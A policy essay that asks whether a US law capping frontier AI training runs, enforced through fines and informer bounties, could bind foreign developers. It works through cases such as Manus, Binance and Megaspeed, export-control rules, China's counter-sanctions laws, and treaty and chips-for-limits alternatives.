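The European Union already tries to use the size of its market to govern foreign technology companies. A company changes its products to satisfy European rules and then sells the same products everywhere, so the rules spread without a treaty. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and later a book.

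Bradford gives five conditions for this to happen. The regulator must have a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them strict. The rules must cover something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to European consumers. And the company must find it impractical or too expensive to make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

A limit on training seems to meet the last condition, because a developer normally trains a model once and sells it worldwide. The same model can't comply with the limit in France and break it in Brazil. But the developer could still train a forbidden model and sell it only where the law allows, since blocking users by country costs a software company very little.

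The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Foreign providers generally have to appoint a representative in the EU, although some open-weight models are exempt. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

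Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market.

A fine based on turnover would deter large developers much more than small ones. Zhipu's revenue for 2025 was about $100 million, so 3% would be $3 million and the €15 million maximum would apply instead. The fine would be less than 1% of what Zhipu raised in July, so the company could treat it as a modest cost of training a better model. Alibaba would have a strong reason to obey, because its revenue was nearly one trillion yuan in the year to March 2025, and 3% of that would be more than $4 billion.

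Italy's data protection authority has acted against two AI companies that valued the Italian market differently. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, added privacy notices and an age check, and returned about a month later. In January 2025 the authority questioned DeepSeek, which answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but the company kept developing models. DeepSeek later accepted a demand that was easier to meet, giving Italy's competition authority commitments about warning users of false answers.

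Other companies have kept products out of Europe or refused to co-operate. Meta did not license the image-processing versions of its Llama 3.2 models to people or companies based in the EU. In 2025 it refused to sign the Commission's voluntary code for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than €90 million in total for collecting photographs of Europeans. Clearview had no European office and argued that the EU's rules did not apply to it. The authorities have struggled to collect the money, and the United States would have the same trouble collecting a fine from a laboratory in Shenzhen.

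These cases suggest that a large market can make a company change its privacy notices or assess its risks, if the company earns enough there to justify the trouble. A ban on training its next model would hurt a frontier developer far more than either of those requirements. Europe alone could probably impose such a ban on Mistral, which is based there, but probably not on DeepSeek.

### Does a country with chips need the market as well?

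Access to American customers is a secondary source of pressure on a developer that still buys American chips or rents American cloud services, because the United States can prevent a training run by withholding compute. It could probably enforce a training limit this way on a new laboratory in France or the Gulf, even if the laboratory sold nothing to Americans.

American customers matter more where the United States has already withheld its best chips, as it has from China, because access to its market is one of the few things it can still offer a developer that obeys. Market access also gives lasting leverage over a company that has stockpiled chips, since chips need replacing only every few years but customers pay every month. Officials can also reopen the market without supplying equipment that the developer could later use to break the limit.

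This leverage may grow if Chinese developers keep expanding abroad. MiniMax earned about $11 million from Americans in nine months of 2025 and could now be earning more than that each month. But much of the growth comes from selling access to models, and a developer worried about American penalties could publish its models' weights and let others sell access instead. The offer of American customers might persuade MiniMax to stay below a training limit, but DeepSeek would have much less reason to accept because its founder funded its growth and it gives its models away.

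## Can foreign firms restructure to escape?

A foreign developer that expected an American training limit could change its address, owners, suppliers or customers before breaking the limit. A lawyer can make some of these changes in a few weeks, and they leave the business much as it was. Other changes mean doing without American chips or customers, and only these remove the threat of losing access to them.

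### Six ways out

The table lists the main moves, with rough estimates of time and cost for a developer with a few hundred employees.

| Move | What the United States loses | What it keeps | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the headquarters | Rules that depend on where a company is based | Control of chips and customers | 3 to 12 months | Up to tens of millions of dollars, and staff who won't move |
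| Put American business in a subsidiary | The parent's assets, if courts respect the separation | The subsidiary's assets and the threat to close the market | 3 to 12 months | A few million dollars |
| Buy through shell companies or resellers | Knowledge of who has the chips | Power to punish the middlemen it catches | Weeks to months | 50% to 100% on top of the hardware price |
| Block American users | The threat to close the market, and often a court's authority | Control of chips | Days | All American revenue |
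| Replace American chips and cloud services | Its strongest threat | Customers, dollar payments and travel | Years | Billions of dollars |
| Train in a separate company with no assets | The collectable fine | Power to cut off computing | Weeks | Under $1 million in legal fees |

A firm could avoid a fine by cheaply setting up a subsidiary with no assets to do the training. The subsidiary could rent servers, borrow staff and owe billions that it could never pay. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent does not owe a subsidiary's debts merely because it owns and controls the subsidiary, although the parent is liable if it ran the polluting plant itself. Congress could write a stricter rule for AI and fine anyone who paid for, staffed or directed a forbidden run. That rule would reach a parent with assets in America. A parent in Hangzhou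 without such assets could ignore it, but its subsidiary would still need chips.

Buying chips through middlemen costs far more than buying them directly. At about $30,000 each, the 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 operations would cost $870 million, and Chinese dealers' markups would add $435 million to $870 million. The quantities are also hard to hide. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each held eight chips, as many AI servers do, together they would supply only about a quarter of the chips needed for that run.

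### Manus moved to Singapore

Manus, a start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore within months of releasing an AI agent in March 2025. The agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research for its user, ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, so Manus did not need to train a frontier model. That spring the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, and the US Treasury asked whether the deal complied with the limits on investing in Chinese AI. By the summer Manus had moved several dozen engineers to Singapore and dismissed most of its other staff in China.

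In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. On 8 January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment. In March the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had stopped two of the founders from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

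Manus wanted better access to American money, so China, rather than the United States, wanted to stop it from leaving. China could still act because it could reach the founders and the technology was first developed there. The United States would have a similar hold on an American developer that moved to Singapore, through the founders' citizenship, homes and relatives.

It would have no such hold on the founders of a French developer that made the same move, but that developer would gain little as long as it needed American chips and customers.

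### Binance kept its American customers

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, started in China in 2017, soon left, and for years said it had no headquarters. In 2019 it announced that its main exchange would stop serving Americans, and a separate American company, Binance.US, opened to serve them instead. According to the Justice Department, the main exchange still kept many of its most valuable American customers, and employees encouraged them to hide their location or register again through foreign companies.

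In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering, money transmission and sanctions, and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, flew to Seattle from the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. He pleaded guilty, resigned and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

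Opening Binance.US did not protect Binance's main exchange, which was still earning money from Americans. The case is encouraging for supporters of a bounty regime. An informer paid a fifth of the penalty would have received about $860 million, and much of the evidence was in employees' messages, which an insider could have copied.

But the settlement also required Binance to leave the American market completely, and Binance remained the world's largest exchange. If it had really turned Americans away in 2019, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case. An AI developer with modest American sales could block American users properly, including large customers that sign up through foreign subsidiaries. It would then be vulnerable only through its chips.

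### Who was using Megaspeed's chips?

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, rents computing power on Nvidia chips to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had separated from a Chinese gaming company two years earlier and had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. American officials suspect that some of its chips went on to China in breach of export controls, but nobody has proved this in court.

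The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

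The case became a public controversy in November 2026. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, American officials have accused a former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

Nvidia had reinstated him by 30 November, when it announced wider export-control and national security programmes, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026).

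Megaspeed says it cooperated with the American inspections. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist on 23 November. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore's prime minister said the next day that his country would continue its own investigation. Singapore had already looked into possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country on their way to Malaysia.

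The government blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. A developer could complete five consecutive 100-day training runs in that time. A paid informer might have shortened the delay, since a technician who can match serial numbers to racks may know more than an inspector on a short visit.

### Satellites without American parts

Some European companies gave up American inputs. In 1999 the United States placed commercial communications satellites under its arms-export rules, after a dispute over American companies' help to China's rocket programme. A European satellite with even one listed American part then needed American permission to be exported, and the United States would not allow it to be launched on a Chinese rocket.

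The manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded with a version of its Spacebus satellite that was supposed to contain no restricted American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of these satellites, starting in 2005. The United States could not stop the launches by refusing a licence, because the manufacturer no longer thought it needed one.

However, some of the satellites contained restricted parts. Aeroflex, an American supplier, had misclassified components and exported them without the right licences. In 2013 it agreed to pay $8 million, and Thales Alenia Space dropped the product, blaming its suppliers. So even a company with years of experience and a strong commercial motive had failed to remove every American part. The next year the United States moved most commercial satellites back to looser controls, partly because American manufacturers complained that they were losing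 business.

An AI developer would find it harder to escape American controls than the satellite maker did. It can't buy a European chip as good as Nvidia's, and the chips that TSMC makes for other designers also depend on American equipment. But an American component is less of an obstacle if the developer only wants to keep training. A satellite maker needed permission for each launch, while a developer can keep using the chips it already has running, without a licence, for as long as they last.

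### Rules that follow the owner

Some US rules apply to companies regardless of where they are located. Since November 2023, for example, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips going to companies from China and other embargoed countries, even when those companies operate elsewhere.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to repeat this in May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the new parts of that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS said it had not, but let genuine data centres keep using the chips they already had. BIS presumes it will refuse a licence for most such exports, according to a January notice in the Federal Register (2026).

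Until September 2025, a company blacklisted on the Entity List could buy through an unlisted subsidiary, as long as the goods stayed with the subsidiary. A separate rule published that month extended the restrictions to any company owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by listed companies combined. Two listed companies with 25% each would trigger the rule. One with 49% would not, although BIS told exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign.

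The 50% rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule will return on that date unless BIS acts again. Until then, a listed developer can still use an unlisted subsidiary, provided no other control applies.

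Private companies can adopt ownership rules too. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries it does not serve, including China.

An owner can get around such tests by selling shares to a friend or controlling a company through contracts. Informers would help here, because an accountant may know who really gives the orders. But the Manus case suggests a larger gap, since a company with no Chinese parent may pass both tests once its founders, staff and headquarters have all left China, even if it still uses much of the same knowledge.

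### What the November 2026 rule closes

The Commerce Department's interim rule of November 2026 is the broadest attempt so far to prevent evasion. BIS released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, during the Megaspeed controversy, and it took effect three days later. It closes, or at least narrows, four routes:

- **Renting abroad.** Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries.
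- **Changing customers later.** A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it starts providing that much computing power to Chinese companies. Those that already did so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".
- **Shipping through a third country.** Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American-owned companies are exempt from this part if suppliers file reports.
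- **Ordering chips through a foreign designer.** Factories such as TSMC's must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted, and designers in countries that face a licence requirement now have fewer ways to show otherwise.

The first change reverses much of a long-standing policy. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Large-scale renting by Chinese developers now needs a licence, though it was generally legal when Megaspeed built its business. The defence bill would require such licences by statute.

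The rule defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's rated speed. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres linked to work as a single system count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The usual exemption for foreign-made products with little American content does not apply, so putting the chips in a foreign-made server does not exempt them.

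At the speeds assumed earlier, a developer using 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, but only about five months for one of 4 × 10^24, Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking. The threshold would therefore stop Chinese companies from renting enough computing power for the largest runs, but a patient developer could still train a model that would have been close to the frontier a year earlier.

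Foreign firms have other ways to escape. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt, although the chips they use can often train a language model too. Suppliers are responsible only for what they know or should have learned through careful checks. The licence applies to chips that leave the United States or move between foreign users, so it probably does not cover a Chinese developer that rents servers in Virginia. American officials could at least order the server provider to disconnect the developer.

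The new rule also formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule and so deletes the export category for model weights. That category was the closest the United States had come to regulating foreign models by their training compute, and it would have been useful to a bounty regime. The new rule sets no limit on training and does not restrict a French or Saudi developer renting chips in Norway.

Still, BIS will consider licence applications for large data centres case by case, without a presumption of denial, so it could already attach a training limit and an insurance requirement to these licences. These conditions would matter only if BIS grants some licences, which the present political mood makes doubtful.

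### Which developers could afford to leave?

A start-up can leave fastest but still needs somewhere to train. It has few buildings or contracts to abandon, and Manus moved within months. It also has little money to collect in fines. But it usually rents its computing power, and its investors expect access to large markets. If American cloud companies and foreign buyers of American chips refused to serve it, it could not pay a smuggler hundreds of millions of dollars or wait for Huawei to catch up. Moving its assets out of reach would make the bounty worthless but would not make the forbidden training run much easier.

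A large company with American revenue can pay for any of the legal changes but would lose more by leaving the American market. Alibaba, for example, has shareholders in New York and a shopping business that uses dollar payments. It could sell its AI laboratory to a new owner with neither, probably within a year or two. The laboratory would then be harder to punish, but it would lose some of Alibaba's money and computing power. Alibaba might prefer to keep the laboratory and obey the limits, unless the Chinese government objected.

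A state-backed laboratory is freest to replace American inputs, because public money can cover smugglers' markups or years of losses on Chinese chips. It would probably remain short of computing power into the 2030s, but it could still break a fixed limit of 10^26 operations per run, because Huawei already makes enough chips in a year for many runs of that size. Such a limit would therefore do little to restrain the developer that the United States most wants to control.

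Mistral and other European developers are in between. They could move their money or block American users, but they have no domestic chip supplier comparable to Huawei. The threat of losing chips would be strongest against companies like these, and most of them are based in allied countries.

### Restructuring before the law arrives

Developers would start restructuring before the first fine. In the earlier example, full restructuring turned a forbidden run from a loss into an expected profit of $1.75 billion. A developer that saw a 40% chance of the law passing could therefore spend almost $700 million preparing and still expect a profit. If Congress then dropped the bill, the United States would have lost much of its hold on that developer without gaining any control over its training.

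A firm's simplest way to prepare is to buy chips early. When the United States extended its controls on Huawei in May 2020, it gave manufacturers 120 days to finish orders already in production, and Huawei used the time to stockpile chips. BIS mostly avoided this in November 2026 by putting its rule into effect three days after publishing it, though existing data centres still got their 90 days. Congress would probably debate a bounty law for months, with the training limit and penalties public, which would give firms time to stock up.

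Congress could discourage some early departures by backdating the law. A 2004 tax law treated certain American companies that had moved abroad as if they were still American, and it covered moves made since March 2003. A bounty law could ignore any change of ownership or headquarters made after the day the bill was introduced. That would work on companies that still had assets or customers in America, but it would not recover chips that a foreign developer bought while the bill was in committee.

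Promising reliable access to developers that stay below the limit would give them less reason to leave. But the 50% rule took effect, lapsed and was given a new return date within 14 months, so a cautious company might start looking for other suppliers anyway.

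## How would other governments respond, and would the enforcing country persist?

A foreign developer deciding whether to obey an American training limit would have to consider whether its own government might forbid it to obey or compensate it for disobeying. It would also have to consider whether the American government might drop the law before punishing anyone.

### Laws against obeying foreign sanctions

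The European Union's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. According to the European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?*, the EU adopted it in response to American measures on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and considers the effects of such laws contrary to international law. After the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions on Iran, the EU added those sanctions to the statute's list.

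European companies left Iran anyway. Total, Maersk and Peugeot had already decided to go when Daimler announced its withdrawal that August, according to a *La Croix* article quoted by Israel National News. In the newspaper's view, these companies feared American sanctions more than anything the EU might do. A company could also leave without openly breaking European law. The legal blog Conflict of Laws predicted that firms would use any economic pretext to wind down without mentioning the sanctions.

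The EU's highest court made this slightly harder in 2021. Telekom Deutschland had cancelled the phone contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, and the bank sued. The court ruled that if the evidence suggested a company was obeying American sanctions, the company had to prove it had another reason for cancelling. But it also told judges to consider whether keeping the contract would cause the company disproportionate losses. Telekom's parent earned about half its revenue in the United States.

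Sidley's *EU Blocking Statute* (2022) said the statute had been "of limited efficacy" so far, but expected the case and planned reforms to strengthen it. A commentary in Tehran Bureau calls it largely symbolic. If the EU added an American AI law to the statute's list, Mistral would probably comply with the American law anyway, as Total did, because losing American chips would hurt it more than a European penalty.

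China has built a stronger version. Its January 2021 rules cover foreign laws that stop Chinese parties from trading normally with third countries, according to Paul Hastings, so they could apply to an American order that kept a Chinese developer off servers in Malaysia. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law followed in June 2021. In April 2026 the State Council issued two decrees that combined and extended these measures, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026).

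Decree 835 is the one that matters most for a bounty regime. The law firm Reed Smith describes how it works:

1. Officials decide whether a foreign measure is "improper", partly by asking whether the conduct it covers has an appropriate connection with the country that made it.
2. Once they have decided, nobody may carry out the measure or help to.
3. The government can put foreigners who do so on a Malicious Entity List, freeze their assets in China, fine them and bar them from trading with China.
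4. It can order a particular company or person not to comply. Anyone who defies the order may lose the right to leave the country.
5. Chinese companies and citizens harmed by the measure can sue those who helped to carry it out.

An American fine for training a model in Hangzhou would almost certainly count as improper. A European insurer with an office in Shanghai could then lose its Chinese assets for enforcing the American limit on its clients. That would undermine the prospect, raised in Extinction Bounties, of international insurers spreading the rules. A Chinese developer could also be punished for obeying the limit. In the earlier worked example, the developer obeys because it expects to lose $2.65 billion by breaking the limit and gain only $2 billion. If its own government fined it more than $650 million for obeying, it would break the limit instead.

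It is too early to know how strongly China will resist. It issued its first blocking order only on 2 May 2026, more than five years after adopting the rules that allow such orders. The order forbids Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise or comply with American sanctions on five oil refiners accused of buying Iranian oil.

### How China traded rare earths for an American rule

China can also retaliate directly. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, missiles and chipmaking. On 29 September BIS issued the 50% rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Ten days later China announced much wider controls. They added five more elements and, for the first time, covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January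 10* (2026). The controls on foreign-made products copied the method of the American foreign direct product rule.

Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists what each side gave up:

| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Suspended the October controls | Suspended the 50% rule for a year |
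| Promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Cut tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points |
| Agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies | Suspended measures against Chinese shipping for a year |
| Promised to buy American soybeans | Kept other tariff increases on hold for a year |

A worldwide training limit would need rules like the 50% rule, and China got the United States to suspend that rule within six weeks. China also kept its April licensing requirements for seven rare earth elements, including two that are critical for high-performance magnets. *China Pauses Some Rare Earth Export Curbs While Retaining Levers of Control* (2025), from the hawkish American think tank FDD, argues that China kept its most powerful means of pressure.

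Neither government has made the truce permanent. In November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). BIS chose the same date for the 50% rule.

China retaliates only some of the time. On 17 November 2026 its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with the new rule on renting chips abroad (Global Times (2026), *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). A week later the ministry kept its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on hold until 27 January (Xinhua (2026), *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). In June, however, it had barred exports of goods with military uses to ten American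 companies, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are trying to build a supply of rare earths outside China (Tao and Qi (2026), *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*).

Fining one Chinese laboratory might lead China to protest or retaliate on a similar scale. Enforcing a limit against all Chinese laboratories would threaten a national priority, and China would have good reason to use its strongest export controls, including those on rare earths. A rare earth shortage would hurt American carmakers and arms companies, which would then lobby against the AI law even though it doesn't regulate them.

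### Sheltering a fined laboratory

Governments have tried to protect companies from American fines before. In 2014 French President François Hollande wrote to President Obama to complain about the penalty facing the bank BNP Paribas for breaking American sanctions. BNP still pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $9 billion, because it could not do business without dollars. An ally that only complains will probably fail too.

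Besides refunding the fine, a government with money to spend could provide chips from its own data centres, give the researchers citizenship or take over the laboratory. American law generally protects a foreign state's property from seizure unless the state uses it for business in the United States, so a court could seize little from a ministry that trained a model for its own use.

A government that took over a laboratory would still need chips. A Gulf state that sheltered a fined developer would risk its own supply of Nvidia hardware, and its data centres may be worth far more to it than the developer. China has less to lose, because the United States already withholds its best chips from China.

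### Could enforcement lead to war?

Extinction Bounties argues that armed conflict is very unlikely because the law would affect only a few thousand researchers, many of whom are worried about what they are building. Recent history gives this claim some support. The United States has blacklisted Huawei, had its chief financial officer arrested and cut China off from advanced chips. China responded with detentions, export controls and investigations of companies, but not with force.

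The number of people affected is a weak reason, though, since very few people build nuclear weapons either. Governments go to war over what they stand to lose. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon cut off most of its oil, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The comparison is loose, because Japan was already at war in China and had limited oil reserves, but it shows that a country may fight when it believes economic pressure will leave it permanently weaker. Many officials in Washington and Beijing describe advanced AI in such terms.

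Taiwan makes this more dangerous. A war there would stop the production of most of the world's advanced AI chips. The fewer of those chips China can get, the less it would lose if a war stopped their production.

Supporters of a bounty regime also have to decide what to do if fines don't work. If a state laboratory ignored every penalty and kept working towards a system that could kill everyone, their beliefs would seem to justify stronger action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating others through AI. The United States might become a target of such sabotage if it stopped foreign training runs while continuing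 its own.

A fine on a private company is therefore very unlikely to start a war. A blockade of a national AI programme is more likely to start one, and a bounty regime could escalate to a blockade if its milder penalties failed.

### American rules that did not last

Foreign governments might also simply wait. Several American policies that resemble parts of a bounty regime changed within months:

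| Policy | First decision | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Issued in January 2025 | BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and removed most of it in November 2026 |
| Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Licence required from April 2025 | Sales allowed again in July 2025 |
| Sales of the faster H200 | Effectively barred since 2023 | Allowed from December 2025 |
| FCPA enforcement | In force since 1977 | Paused in February 2025, then resumed in June under narrower guidelines |

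Morrison Foerster reports that industry, partners and allies all protested against the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia lobbied for the chip sales, and the government asked for 15% of the H20 revenue and later 25% of the H200 revenue. In his order on bribery, President Trump argued that strict enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign ones. Lobbyists could use each of these arguments against a limit on AI training.

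Congress has often pushed for tighter controls. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes lawmakers working to tighten the controls on China while the administration loosened some of them. Morrison Foerster also sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls since October 2022, despite the "fits and starts". A foreign developer could reasonably expect American pressure of some kind to continue for years, but could not count on any particular rule surviving. A bounty regime needs a rule to last long enough for courts to apply it.

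### Why a bounty regime has to last

Suppose the enforcing country punishes the developer in the worked example three years after its training run, which would be quick for an investigation, a trial and an appeal. Suppose also that the government has a 20% chance of abandoning the law each year. The chance that the law is still in force after three years is 0.8³, or about 51%. The developer's expected loss then falls from $2.65 billion to $1.36 billion, which is less than the $2 billion it would gain, so it breaks the limit. The developer would obey only if the yearly chance of abandonment were below about 9%.

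Officials can cut off chips much faster than they can collect a fine, so delay weakens the threat of a cutoff less. Delay hurts informers most, because they receive the bounty only at the end of the process. An engineer who has copied training logs can't undo the risk if a new president suspends the programme two years later.

Congress could make the law more durable. A statute is harder to undo than a BIS rule, and a long time limit for prosecutions would let a future administration punish offences that the current one ignored. The risk of later prosecution is one reason many companies kept their anti-bribery programmes during the FCPA pause. Congress could also let informers sue on the government's behalf. But in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed that the government can have such a case dismissed over the informer's objection,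 even if it initially declined to join.

### Would the United States limit its own developers?

A law that fined Zhipu and Mistral but spared OpenAI would look like protection for American companies, so few allies would help enforce it. The United States would have to accept the same limit at home, where most of the largest training runs take place.

Some of the people whom AI limits would bind are asking for them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly to give risk prevention time to keep up (Amodei, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on the advice of the company that is winning.

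In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made the proposal more specific. It called for a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing, and for a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his proposal is much milder than the near-ban that Extinction Bounties favours.

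Even this plan met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture. In November, Trump told reporters that guardrails were acceptable if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month, on 19 November, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

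The United States has to limit its own companies before others will take the law seriously, but its politicians won't do that until others are limited, because the American lead is so short. By early December the best Chinese open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by about 93 days, so a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of that lead. A strict limit on training would use up all of it unless Chinese developers were bound too. Congress might get around this deadlock with a law that took effect only once China or a group of allies had adopted a similar one, though the United States would then no longer be acting alone.

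Talks with China have not yet gone that far. A meeting in May 2026 produced no signed agreement on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. They hugged briefly, but disputes over AI chips continued (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but gave no details.

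### A coalition with the chipmaking allies

Extinction Bounties favors having a coalition of countries pass matching laws. Its suggested members include every major supplier of chipmaking machines and memory, but not Taiwan. Taiwan would have to join too, because it makes nearly all the leading chips.

Matching laws in other countries would remove many of the obstacles that one country faces when acting alone. A Dutch or Japanese court could fine a developer under its own law, so nobody would have to persuade it to enforce an American penalty. The EU would have no reason to block a law it had also passed. An informer who fled China could settle safely in any of the member countries.

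American pressure can help to start such a coalition. The United States restricted chipmaking equipment on its own in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan added their own controls the next year. But that policy was aimed at China. If the first American fine fell on Mistral, a French company, European governments would probably defend it instead of joining the coalition. The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, which put many friendly countries in its middle tier, suggests that allies resist controls that treat them as suspects.

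### A treaty

Supporters of a treaty think that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger people everywhere, so a law with gaps is not enough. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would create an international agency, ban large training runs and monitor medium-sized ones. Countries would move their chips into facilities that the agency could monitor. This requirement would cover anyone with more than about eight H100s, which together cost $200,000 to $300,000.

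Scher thinks new chips are fairly easy to track, because about three factories make the main component of nearly all of them. A country that suspected another of hiding a data centre could demand an inspection. The draft would also ban research that makes AI more capable, and Scher admits that nobody yet has a good way to check compliance with that ban.

Bounties could be useful inside a treaty like this, which already relies partly on whistleblowers. Each member could pay people who report hidden chips on its own territory. Denying access to countries that stay out also has a precedent in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with non-members. Scher notes that the market for those chemicals was worth only about $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion.

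American bounties introduced before the treaty could make the treaty harder to negotiate. Under the treaty, China would have to declare its data centres and let inspectors in. If those declarations could help informers claim fines in American courts, China would have good reason to declare nothing. The United States would probably have to offer an amnesty for past training runs and stop paying for reports about facilities that a country had declared.

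### Chips in exchange for limits

Another group of proposals would reward countries for accepting limits. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed in *Chips for Peace* (2024) that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The proposal is modeled on the approach to nuclear power under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and received help with civilian reactors.

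Export controls give this offer its value, because no government would accept limits in return for chips it could already buy. The offer would probably appeal to the Gulf states, India and Brazil, which want data centres but cannot make advanced chips.

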